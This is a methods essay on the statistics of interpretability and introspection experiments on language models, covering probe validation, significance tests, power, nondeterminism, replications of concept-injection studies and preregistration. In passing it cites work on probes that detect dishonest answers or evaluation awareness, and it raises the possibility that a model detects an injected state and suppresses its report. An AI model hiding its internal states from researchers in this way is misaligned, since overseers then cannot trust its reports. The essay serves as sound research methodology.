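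Frank applied a stricter version of this rule by leaving out one political topic at a time. Average accuracy at the best layer was still 94–100%, which is much better evidence of a general distinction than a perfect fit to the training data.

The researcher also has to choose the layer and the value of λ using only the training folds. Otherwise, the test prompts influence the probe before it is tested on them. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) states that its layer choice was not fully separate from the held-out data, so it presents its scores as evidence that a probe can recover the labels, not as unbiased estimates of how well the best layer generalises.

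### How uncertain is the accuracy?

Suppose a probe correctly labels 16 of 20 new prompts. The Wilson interval gives a range of true accuracies compatible with this result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of test prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.8 and n = 20, the centre is 0.752 and the margin is 0.168, so the interval runs from 58% to 92%. The probe is probably better than chance, but it could be barely useful or very accurate. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

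| Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76–84% |

Even a perfect score leaves a model's true accuracy uncertain. Frank reports zero-width intervals for three models that scored 100%, apparently because the bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed results, and if those are all correct, every resample is too. The Wilson interval for 48 correct answers out of 48 starts at 93%.

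These intervals assume that the test results are independent, but in cross-validation they are not quite, because the training sets overlap. In simple experiments motivated by brain imaging, Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found errors of around ±10 percentage points with 100 samples. Varoquaux also warns that the usual standard error, calculated from the differences between folds, strongly underestimates the uncertainty.

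Showing that a probe beats a baseline takes more data than showing that it beats chance. Suppose the probe gets 16 of the same 20 prompts right and an input-only predictor gets 12. If they disagree on six prompts, the probe must be right on five of those and the baseline on one. McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. Six flips of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as five to one in 14 of 64 equally likely outcomes, so p = 0.22, and the probe's 20-point advantage could easily be luck.

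### The smallest possible p-value

A sign-flip test suits matched pairs. The researcher subtracts the control score from the self-referential score in each pair and averages the differences. If self-reference has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher can therefore flip the signs in every possible way and count how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* describes the same procedure in brain imaging, where researchers flip signs by participant.

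If four pairs give differences of 3, 2, 4 and −1, the total is 8. Of the 16 ways to assign signs to these differences, two give a total of 8 or more and two give −8 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/16, or 0.25. If all four differences were positive, only the all-positive and all-negative assignments would give totals that extreme, and p would be 2/16, or 0.125. A study with four pairs therefore cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with this test, however large the differences are.

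| Pairs | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 0.001 |

Other tests can give a smaller p-value from four pairs, but they rely on extra assumptions. A t-test can give p < 0.05 if the differences are nearly equal, but it assumes they are normally distributed, which four values are too few to check. A permutation test that ignores the pairing and shuffles the labels among all eight prompts has 70 possible arrangements, so its p-value can be as low as 0.029. However, it treats a sentence about a bridge and a sentence about feelings as interchangeable, which defeats the purpose of matching the prompts.

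With larger samples there are too many arrangements to try, so researchers use a random selection. The usual formula is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{shuffles that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}.$$

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on 100 prompts, with activations of 8,192 numbers each. It reran the whole procedure, including cross-validation, with 200 shuffles at each layer, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005.

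### How many pairs does a study need?

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For paired prompts, the relevant effect size δ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. At the 5% level, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\delta}\right)^2 + 2.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 2 is a correction for small samples.

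| Paired effect size | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 200 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 10 |

Six pairs can give a p-value below 0.05 only if all six differences have the same sign. With a paired effect of 0.5 and normally distributed differences, each difference has a 69% chance of being positive. All six are positive only about 11% of the time, so a study of this size would usually miss the effect.

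Matching prompts closely with their controls reduces the number of pairs needed. The paired effect size equals d/√(2(1 − r)), where d is the ordinary Cohen's d and r is the correlation between the two scores in a pair. For d = 0.5, a study needs 65 pairs if the scores are uncorrelated, 34 if r = 0.5 and 15 if r = 0.8. Writing closer controls can therefore take less work than adding more loosely matched pairs.

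### Searching over layers

Researchers seldom know in advance which layer to examine, so they often test them all. If there were no effect at any of Gemma's 34 layers and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be

$$1 - 0.95^{34} \approx 0.83.$$

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but it is still likely to be far above 5%.

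In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they did not correct for the number of tests, some brain regions appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recreates the problem using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. It correlated activations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences for many combinations of layer and principal component, and some correlations had p-values below 0.05. These would probably no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. However, a probe on the same random network also beat chance in cross-validation, so studies still need an untrained baseline even if they correct for the number of tests.

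The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/34, or about 0.0015. A sign-flip test needs at least 11 pairs to reach that, and a test with random shuffles needs at least 679 shuffles. The correction is also stricter than necessary when layers resemble each other. A permutation test on the maximum takes that resemblance into account:

1. Calculate the effect at every layer, divided by its standard error so that layers with large activations do not dominate. Record the largest value.
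2. Flip the sign of a random selection of pairs. Use the same flips at every layer.
3. Recalculate the effect at every layer and record the largest value again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 999 times.
5. Add 1 to the number of recorded maxima that are at least as large as the real one, and divide by 1,000.

For a two-sided test, the researcher uses the largest absolute effect as each maximum. Using the same sign flips at every layer preserves the similarity between layers. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* says that brain-imaging researchers shuffle complete images for the same reason. It also explains that the maximum is the right quantity to compare because a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its largest result exceeds the threshold. The same shuffles give a corrected p-value for every individual test, according to *Permutation inference for the general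 linear model*. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is still 0.125.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows how much luck can raise the best layer's score. It measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layers averaged 0.557 across 16 combinations of model and writing style, and one reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71–0.77. A best-layer score of 0.60 would be well above the shuffled-label average but below the 0.622 that one layer reached by chance.

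Another solution is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and test it on another. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) made 480 probes from six datasets and 80 layers, used a selection test to pick the best probe from each dataset, and validated only those six. Dadfar also searched all the layers of Llama for the one where steering most increased introspective vocabulary, then measured the effect at that layer in separate batches of 200 runs, so that luck in the search would not inflate the measurement.

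### Were the Gemma pilot's recurring layers a coincidence?

The Gemma pilot's main evidence for specialised layers was that the same few layers kept scoring highly. The experimenters made eight comparisons (four prompt pairs, each with two kinds of ablation) and, for each one, listed up to five candidate layers with the highest scores. Layers 5, 6 and 8 each appeared in four of the eight lists.

Suppose each list contained five of the 34 layers chosen at random. A given layer would appear on a list with probability 5/34, or 0.147. If the lists were independent, the expected number of layers appearing at least four times would be

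$$34\sum_{k=4}^{8}\binom{8}{k}(0.147)^k(0.853)^{8-k} \approx 0.7.$$

Three or more such layers would turn up only two or three times in 100, so on this assumption the recurrence looks unusual.

But the lists are not independent, because both kinds of ablation disable the same component on the same prompts. If they always agreed, there would really be only four lists, each counted twice. A layer would then need to appear on two of the four, and the expected number is

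$$34\left[1-(0.853)^4-4(0.147)(0.853)^3\right] \approx 3.6.$$

At least three layers would recur about 82% of the time. The pilot's three recurring layers would be slightly fewer than chance predicts.

The truth lies somewhere between these cases, because the two ablations did not always agree. For the Google sentence, one scored highest at layer 6 and the other at layer 4. Each recurring layer also appeared for three prompt pairs, but if the ablations had agreed completely, two pairs would have produced four appearances. Some layers may matter more for almost any sentence, which would make recurrence more likely even if they had no special role in self-reference. The experimenters also required a score above 0.5, so the two weakest prompt pairs may have produced shorter lists, which would make recurrence less likely. The pilot cannot settle the question, but a maximum test on a few dozen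 better-matched pairs could.

### Why early effects often shrink

Small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find. If the true effect is modest, a small study will reach significance only when chance makes the effect look large. In simulations reported in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, the true difference was 1.0, but the average estimate among significant results was about 1.4 at 46% power and about 1.8 at 22% power. Correcting for many tests makes this worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out, because an estimate must be even larger to pass the stricter threshold. A study that searches 34 layers and applies a proper correction can therefore correctly detect an effect but badly overestimate its size.

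*Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* reports a larger figure for brain recordings. With samples of 30, 98.6% of significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. The study measures effects as a share of variance, which for small effects grows with the square of Cohen's d, so a fivefold inflation is a little over twofold in d.

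Dadfar's transfer test gave d = 8.87 in a pilot with five prompts per group and d = 4.27 (95% confidence interval 3.08 to 6.51) in a later test with 20 per group. Dadfar attributes the drop to small-sample inflation and treats the second figure as the reliable one.

Sample size probably explains only part of the difference between 8.87 and 4.27. Cohen's d is biased upward in small samples, but with five prompts per group the bias is only about 10%, and correcting for it would reduce 8.87 to 8.0. Sampling error can add much more. Yet if the true effect were 4.27 and the scores were normally distributed, a pilot of this size would produce 8.87 or more only about 2% of the time. The later test also used more diverse prompts. Similar prompts have similar scores, which makes the standard deviation small and d large. The pilot may have accurately measured an effect for a narrow set of prompts that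 did not represent introspective prompts in general.

Small samples can also produce apparent effects that disappear with more prompts. With eight prompts per condition, Frank's first comparison of how models answered politically sensitive questions seemed to show differences in many models. With 32 prompts per condition, most of these differences disappeared, and the remaining ones were concentrated in a few models.

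### How much data does a probe need?

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate from a pilot study how much data a probing experiment needs. The researcher measures the difference in accuracy between two probes, or between probes on two models, and puts half of that difference into a formula from learning theory. The formula gives an upper limit on how far a trained probe can fall short of the best possible one, and solving it for the sample size gives a recommendation. Zhu and colleagues then checked how much data McNemar's test actually needed to detect the difference with 80% power.

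| Comparison | Recommended training examples | Training examples at which the test reached 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged copy | 17,331–49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe | 158,315–4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear probe and multi-layer perceptron | 801,472–7,757,460 | Not reached at about 65,600 |

The recommended sample sizes were sufficient wherever there was a detectable difference, but they were at least nine times too high. They were also unstable, because they depend on the inverse square of the difference measured in the pilot. In one pilot, the gap between BERT and GloVe happened to be 0.9 percentage points instead of the usual three to five, and the recommended sample size jumped to 4.6 million.

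The formula also wrongly sets the number of possible probes at 2³² × 769. With 2³² possible values for each of 769 weights, there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ combinations. The correct count would make the recommendations more than 300 times higher and useless for planning, so the measured power is more useful. Each successful comparison in the table also had a test set a quarter the size of its training set, so even the easier one needed 256 test examples.

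Newer work is more encouraging about training probes on few examples. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used roughly 100 examples per class, which it describes as consistent with recent practice. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with as few as one positive example. With one to ten positives, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of each. With 50 or more positives, the benefit almost vanished. Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples.

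This approach is risky for studies of self-monitoring. Negative examples are easy to collect only if almost any text will do, but a probe trained with text about lakes or recipes as its negatives would learn to detect the topic of AI instead of self-monitoring. The benefit was also inconsistent when Tyagi and Heimersheim trained on email spam and tested on text messages, a much smaller change than from self-reference to self-monitoring.

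Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, explains why estimates of how much training data a probe needs differ so much. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 examples and measured how many they needed to achieve half of their eventual improvement. The median was 22 for detecting high-stakes situations or harmful replies, but 164 for detecting whether a reply followed an instruction. For a single kind of conversation, the median was only 7 to 11 for all three concepts. The medians differed because a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation worked on the others, while a probe trained on one way of failing to follow an instruction often missed the rest.

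Self-reference could resemble either case. The Gemma pilot had one prompt pair each for identity, training, abilities and feelings. If training on one of these topics did not help with the others, a probe might need about ten examples of each to get halfway to its best performance. A researcher can check whether it helps by training the probe on three of the topics and testing it on the fourth.

A researcher may be able to train a good probe on ten prompts but still needs many more to find out how good it is. Across the three concepts, Checkervarty tested the probes on 6,462 conversations and used about 2,600 more to decide when to stop training.

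### When a few prompts are enough

A few prompts can establish that something happens at least once. If the claim is that some model can locate an altered sentence under some conditions, one convincing case proves it. In the nine-sentence test by Rubin and colleagues, guessing is right one time in nine. If the experimenter chooses the sentence at random each time, that holds even for a model with a favourite digit. The chance of guessing correctly in at least four of five trials is then

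$$5\left(\tfrac19\right)^4\left(\tfrac89\right)+\left(\tfrac19\right)^5 \approx 0.0007.$$

Even if the experimenter tried 20 combinations of layer and strength, the chance of such a result in at least one of them would be at most 1.4%. Detecting a large planted effect takes few trials because the experimenter knows the right answer and the chance level. The result would still be little evidence about other texts, vectors or models.

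One reliable counterexample can also refute a universal claim. In Dadfar's transfer test, a prompt about the architecture of computer processors scored as high on the "introspection direction" as some of the introspective prompts. Dadfar attributes this to its frequent use of the word "processing". If the score is reproducible, this prompt refutes the claim that only self-examination produces high scores, though it does not show how common such exceptions are.

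Showing that something never happens takes far more than a few prompts. If a model fails to report its state on all four prompts in a study, its true success rate on such prompts could still be as high as 53%, because a model with that rate would fail four times in a row about 5% of the time. The upper limit falls to 14% after 20 failures and to 5% after about 60. The prompts must be independent, since repeated runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

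## Repeating a study across sessions, prompts and models

Repeating a prompt in a new session should produce the same activations at every token of the prompt, because the model's weights haven't changed and nothing carries over between sessions unless the product stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the prompt. The sessions start to differ only when the model samples its answer, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one. Retesting a person, by contrast, shows whether a result survives changes in the person, who may have slept or practised in between.

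How much a repeat adds therefore depends on whether the researcher measures after a fixed prompt or on sampled text. The Gemma pilot compared next-token probabilities after fixed prompts, so a hundred more runs would have returned essentially the same numbers. Dadfar's ten runs per prompt differed because the activations came from text Llama had sampled. Those runs show how much the result varies for the two prompts used, but not what would happen with a third.

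### How exact is an exact repeat?

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that such differences can change which token a model picks when the top candidates are close in probability.

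The order of the additions can depend on batch size, the number of prompts a server processes together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls this the most common source of numerical noise. On a shared server, other people's traffic can therefore change a model's answer even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The models processed the same texts in batches of 4, 8 and 16, and always picked the most likely token. The table shows how often a change in batch size changed the output:

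| Number format | Different first token | Different token by position 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0% | 0% |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 2.1% | 25% |

Bfloat16 is less precise than float16 but covers a wider range of numbers. With bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved the prompt activations by about 1% of their length or less.

Khatri also trained probes to detect spam and the sentiment of film reviews. Across all the changes of batch size and format, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of the prompts changed. For generated text, 0.12–0.15% changed where the two runs had produced the same tokens and 12.9% where they had not. Rounding itself can therefore have little effect on probes' classifications, but it can lead to different text, which changes what the probes measure.

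This noise is negligible next to a large planted state. The vector that Rubin and colleagues added at strength 4 was about 400 times as long as a 1% disturbance. But changing the number format can also break a model completely. In float16, the activations of Gemma 3 4B, the pilot's model, exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and every activation that Khatri recorded from the middle layer onwards was invalid.

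### What each kind of repetition supports

| What changes | How to vary it | What a stable result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | Same prompt, fresh session, new seed | The model usually answers this prompt in this way |
| Paraphrase | New wordings of the same request | The result does not depend on one wording |
| Concept | New planted concepts | The result extends to similar concepts |
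| Order in a conversation | Shuffle the questions, or ask each in its own session | Earlier answers did not cause later ones |
| Model version | Other training stages, sizes and developers | The result is not peculiar to one set of weights |
| Numerical precision | The same runs in 16-bit and 32-bit | Rounding did not create or hide the effect |
| Software | A second program for the injection or the probe | A bug or default setting did not create or hide the effect |

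Question order matters because a model can read its earlier answers. Suppose a model picks "yes" or "no" at random for the first of 20 detection questions in a conversation and then repeats that answer. About half of the conversations will contain 20 "yes" answers, but each conversation provides only one independent observation.

The effects of model version and software are easy to confuse. The same published weights can perform differently at different hosting companies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* attributes this to numerical noise and to differences in prompt templates, compression and serving software. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can create the ability being studied, in which case a repeat on a fine-tuned model tests a different claim.

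Lederman and Mahowald withdrew part of their argument after testing new prompts. When they injected concepts into Qwen3 235B at early layers, it answered "yes" much more often about itself than about another model. An earlier version of their paper took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt, which included a conversation transcript. When they asked about Qwen itself in three prompts of similar length, its "yes" rate at the early layers dropped to about the level for the other model. With a short prompt about another model, the "yes" rate rose, though it often stayed below the rate for Qwen itself. They still see some support for direct access, but are less confident than before. Running more seeds with the original prompts would have measured the gap more precisely without showing that it was misleading.

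### Why 400 trials can be worth 19

Repeated runs of one prompt or concept give a better estimate of its success rate, but they add little to an estimate for prompts or concepts in general, because the runs share whatever makes that one easy or hard. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the size of this shared effect. For yes-or-no results, it is the variance of the concepts' true success rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. If half of all concepts succeed 10% of the time and the other half 40%, p is 0.25, the variance is 0.0225, and ρ is 0.0225/0.1875, or 0.12.

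With N trials in total and m trials per concept, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Take two concepts with 200 trials each and assume that ρ is 0.1. The effective sample size is 400/(1 + 199 × 0.1) = 400/20.9, or about 19. The 400 trials carry as much information about the average concept as 19 trials that each use a different one. Running 1,000 trials per concept would raise this only to 19.8. Spreading the same 400 trials over more concepts helps far more:

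| Concepts × trials each | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 200 | 19 | 4 |
| 20 × 20 | 138 | 38 |
| 50 × 8 | 235 | 89 |
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 400 |

The same reasoning applies to prompts. Lederman and Mahowald's main experiment used 61,575 injection trials on Qwen, 75 for each of 821 concepts. If the correlation between trials on the same concept (ρ) is 0.1, these are equivalent to about 7,300 independent trials. But every trial used the same question, so for claims about other wordings the sample size is one.

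### Resampling whole prompts or concepts

If the trials are clustered by concept, a researcher who uses a bootstrap to estimate uncertainty should resample whole concepts:

1. List the concepts, each with all of its trials.
2. Draw the same number of concepts at random, allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the success rate from all the trials of the concepts drawn.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

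Suppose four concepts succeed on 8, 2, 1 and 1 of their ten trials, for an average of 30%. Resampling individual trials gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Resampling whole concepts gives about 15, because the average depends heavily on whether the first concept is in the sample. If a study runs each item with and without an intervention, resampling should keep the two runs together, as it does in *OWMI*, the published code for Ferrara's study of eight open models.

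A mixed model estimates the variation between concepts and between wordings at the same time. For wording w and concept c, it could take the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + v_w + (\beta_1 + u_c)\,x,$$

where p is the chance of a "yes" and x is 1 with an injection and 0 without. The term v shifts the answers for each wording, and u makes the injection more or less effective for each concept. Suppose β₀ = −4, β₁ = 3 and v = 0. The chance of a "yes" is 2% without an injection and 27% with a typical concept. It is 50% for a concept with u = 1 and 12% for one with u = −1. If β₁ remains clearly above zero after the model allows for this variation, the effect probably extends beyond the concepts tested.

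Neither method can make up for having only two concepts. The bootstrap has only three possible samples (the first concept twice, the second twice, or one of each), and a mixed model has almost no data for estimating the spread between concepts. If every trial fails, the data also contain no information about ρ.

### Merrill's null result on Llama 405B

*Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, published by Merrill in May 2026, reports an attempt to repeat Lindsey's concept injection experiment. Lindsey's results left open whether introspective awareness is a general property of large models trained as assistants, a product of Anthropic's training, or specific to its most advanced Claude models. Outsiders cannot inject vectors into Claude because Anthropic does not release the weights. Merrill therefore tested the first possibility on Llama 3.1 405B, the closest open match,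 and expected a weaker effect but some successes.

Merrill injected "love" and "all caps" at layer 84 of 126, about two thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18. With two versions of the prompt and 20 trials for each combination, this made 400 trials. Another 80 trials had no injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses by criteria modelled on Lindsey's, which required the model to report an injection before naming the right concept and to remain coherent.

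None of the 400 injected trials met these criteria, and the 80 control trials produced no false positives. With "all caps", the answers were coherent below a strength of about 11 but did not mention the concept. Above that strength, they named it but degenerated into strings of "caps caps caps". The same switch happened at a lower strength with "love". Merrill tried more strengths around the switch and repeated the test at layers 70, 90 and 100, but still had no successes.

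Merrill gives four reasons why the result might be wrong:

- To fit the model on rented hardware at an affordable price, Merrill used 8-bit weights, and this compression may have distorted the residual stream. Khatri's results offer little reassurance here, because those experiments did not use 8-bit weights.
- Anthropic probably used different software for its injections, and a small difference in the code could explain the null result.
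- The budget allowed only two concepts, which may happen to be hard for Llama.
- Llama may detect the injection and suppress the report, as the work of Macar and colleagues suggests other models do. Merrill did not test for this.

The study also lacked a positive control, a case in which the same set-up is known to produce a success.

If n independent trials produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p for which

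$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

The upper bound on the rate is about 0.7% for 0 of 400 trials and 3.7% for 0 of 80. The 0.7% bound applies to the average over both concepts, both prompts and all five strengths at layer 84. Lindsey's 20% is the rate at the best layer and strength, so it is fairer to compare it with the 3.7% bound for the 80 trials at each strength. That bound is still far below 20%, so Merrill's result is good evidence that these two concepts do not produce the effect in this compressed model at this layer.

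The result supports a much weaker conclusion about other concepts. With an effective sample size of 19, the upper bound rises to about 14%. In the extreme case, if an injection always worked for 20% of concepts and never for the rest, two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64% of the time, however many trials each had.

### Repetitions that found a signal

Merrill's result seems to conflict with that of Lederman and Mahowald, who found detection rates of up to 31.7% in the same model. One possible explanation is that Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent answers, while Merrill counted every trial. If 5 of 100 answers are coherent and one of those reports an injection, the detection rate is 20% by their count and 1% by Merrill's. They also told their judge to be "VERY lenient" about names, so "weather" counted as correct for "lightning".

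The layer may matter even more. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results with Llama at layer 30, where it named the right concept in 12.9% of coherent answers. At layer 80, close to Merrill's main setting, the rate was only 0.7%. If their layer labels are percentages of depth, the best setting is about layer 38, still far earlier than any that Merrill tried. At a true rate of 0.7%, 400 independent trials would contain no successes about 6% of the time, and incoherent answers or clustering by concept would make a zero count more likely. Both studies may therefore be right, with Merrill having tested layers where Llama rarely succeeds.

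Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated their study on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using three seeds for each model. Their measures were less strict than Merrill's because they used token probabilities and did not require a correct written report. Llama detected injections fairly well with some prompts, but its token probabilities carried at most 0.92 bits of information about which concept had been injected, compared with the 3.2 bits that perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry. The prompts that made Llama more sensitive to injections did not reliably help it identify the concept (r = 0.23, p = 0.32), so repeating the detection result does not imply that identification would repeat too.

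These results count against Merrill's tentative conclusion that the ability comes from Anthropic's training at the scale of its largest models, but they don't refute it, because no open model has clearly matched Claude on the strict criteria. Testing the conclusion would require comparing two versions of a large model that differ only in that training.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* is a better example of how to report a null result. Ferrara altered activations in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, almost exactly chance. A non-significant difference alone would not show that the effect is small, so Ferrara used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a stated size. The test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage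 points. As a positive control, a model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs in the same set-up.

The tight bound applies to an average over these models and interventions, and is probably tight partly because some models hardly varied their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, gave the same answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. An average can also hide real differences, as in *Introspection or Entropy*, where large effects in opposite directions cancelled out across 14 models. A study of several models should therefore report each model's results separately.

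### Tests across sessions

An August 2026 review of LessWrong posts about introspection found no experiment with language models that spanned more than one session. It covered 101 posts, 22 of them about language models. An AI system with persistent memory did the literature search, analysis and drafting, and the human author took responsibility for the result. The review was limited to one tag on one forum, so such experiments may exist elsewhere.

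The review proposes a protocol for systems that carry memories from one session to the next. Its two authors had already registered a related plan, which the review discloses, but had run neither that protocol nor a second one on whether self-reports change later behaviour. The main protocol has five steps:

1. The system predicts how it will behave in specified situations, such as whether it will hold or revise an opinion under pressure.
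2. The experimenters keep the predictions out of its memory, so that it cannot simply act to fulfil them.
3. Outside observers make the same predictions from the system's past transcripts, with more history than the system itself carries.
4. The experimenters create the situations in later sessions, without knowing either set of predictions.
5. The score is the system's accuracy minus the observers' accuracy.

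Using observers is sound, for the same reasons as with any self-report. But the review claims too much when it says the design guarantees a metacognitive representation because the future choice does not yet exist in the activations. A model could predict that it will decline a request just from knowing that assistants usually do. Even if the model clearly outperformed the observers, it might be using stored knowledge of its own habits, so the result would not show that it monitors its current processing.

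For a model without memory, a delay between the prediction and the behaviour adds nothing, because the two are separate fresh runs and their order makes no difference. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of predicted and measured behaviour already tests much the same ability. A later study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, includes questions that the model answers after finishing another task, but these questions concern a change made within the same context.

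Sessions without shared memory could provide a negative control. The experimenter injects a concept in one session and asks about it in another. No information about the injection can reach the second session, so the model should do no better than chance. A higher score would reveal a fault in the experiment, such as steering left on after the first session.

### What to fix in advance and publish

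Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the main data. The plan should cover the wording of the prompts and the other choices in the study.

| Item | Fix in advance | Publish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and concepts | The full list, and which ones belong to the pilot | Results for each prompt and concept |
| Layers and strengths | The main setting, or the rule for choosing it | The full sweep, including failures |
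| Exclusions | Rules for incoherent, repetitive or unreadable answers | The number excluded in each condition, and results with them included |
| Model version | The exact weights, number format and compression | The software versions, hardware and batch size |
| Seeds | The number of runs per prompt and their seeds | The seed and sampling settings of every run |
| Raw outputs | The judge's instructions and the scoring code | Every answer, before and after scoring |

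A rule for exclusions should not depend on the outcome. Lederman and Mahowald tried nine injection strengths on Llama and kept four for their main results. A strength qualified if it produced some coherent answers at every layer and a detection rate of at least 25% at the best layer. The second condition favours strengths with high detection rates, whether through ability or luck. Their appendix shows the weaker results at low strengths, so readers can judge how much the choice matters. With a preregistered plan, they could have chosen the strengths using 50 pilot concepts and reported the rates for the other 771.

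A study also needs to give the numbers behind any exclusion. *OWMI* reports that Ferrara ran a ninth model, Qwen3 14B, and dropped it because only 5 of its 384 trials could be scored. The page also warns that models that reason before answering can run out of space before they give a usable answer. Without these details, a reader might think the model was left out because it failed to detect anything.

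Other people can catch mistakes of interpretation if they have the raw outputs. Ferrara first reported that one model's confidence predicted whether its answer was correct, but later corrected this because the model had given the same answer every time. If a model always answers "no change", it is right on every unaltered run and wrong on every altered one, so any drop in confidence after an alteration will seem to predict its errors. The confidence did carry a signal about the alteration, but it was not evidence that the model could judge its own answers.

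Merrill's published responses could also help resolve the disagreement over Llama. Anyone can rescore the 400 answers using Lederman and Mahowald's looser rules and count how many report an injection without naming the concept.
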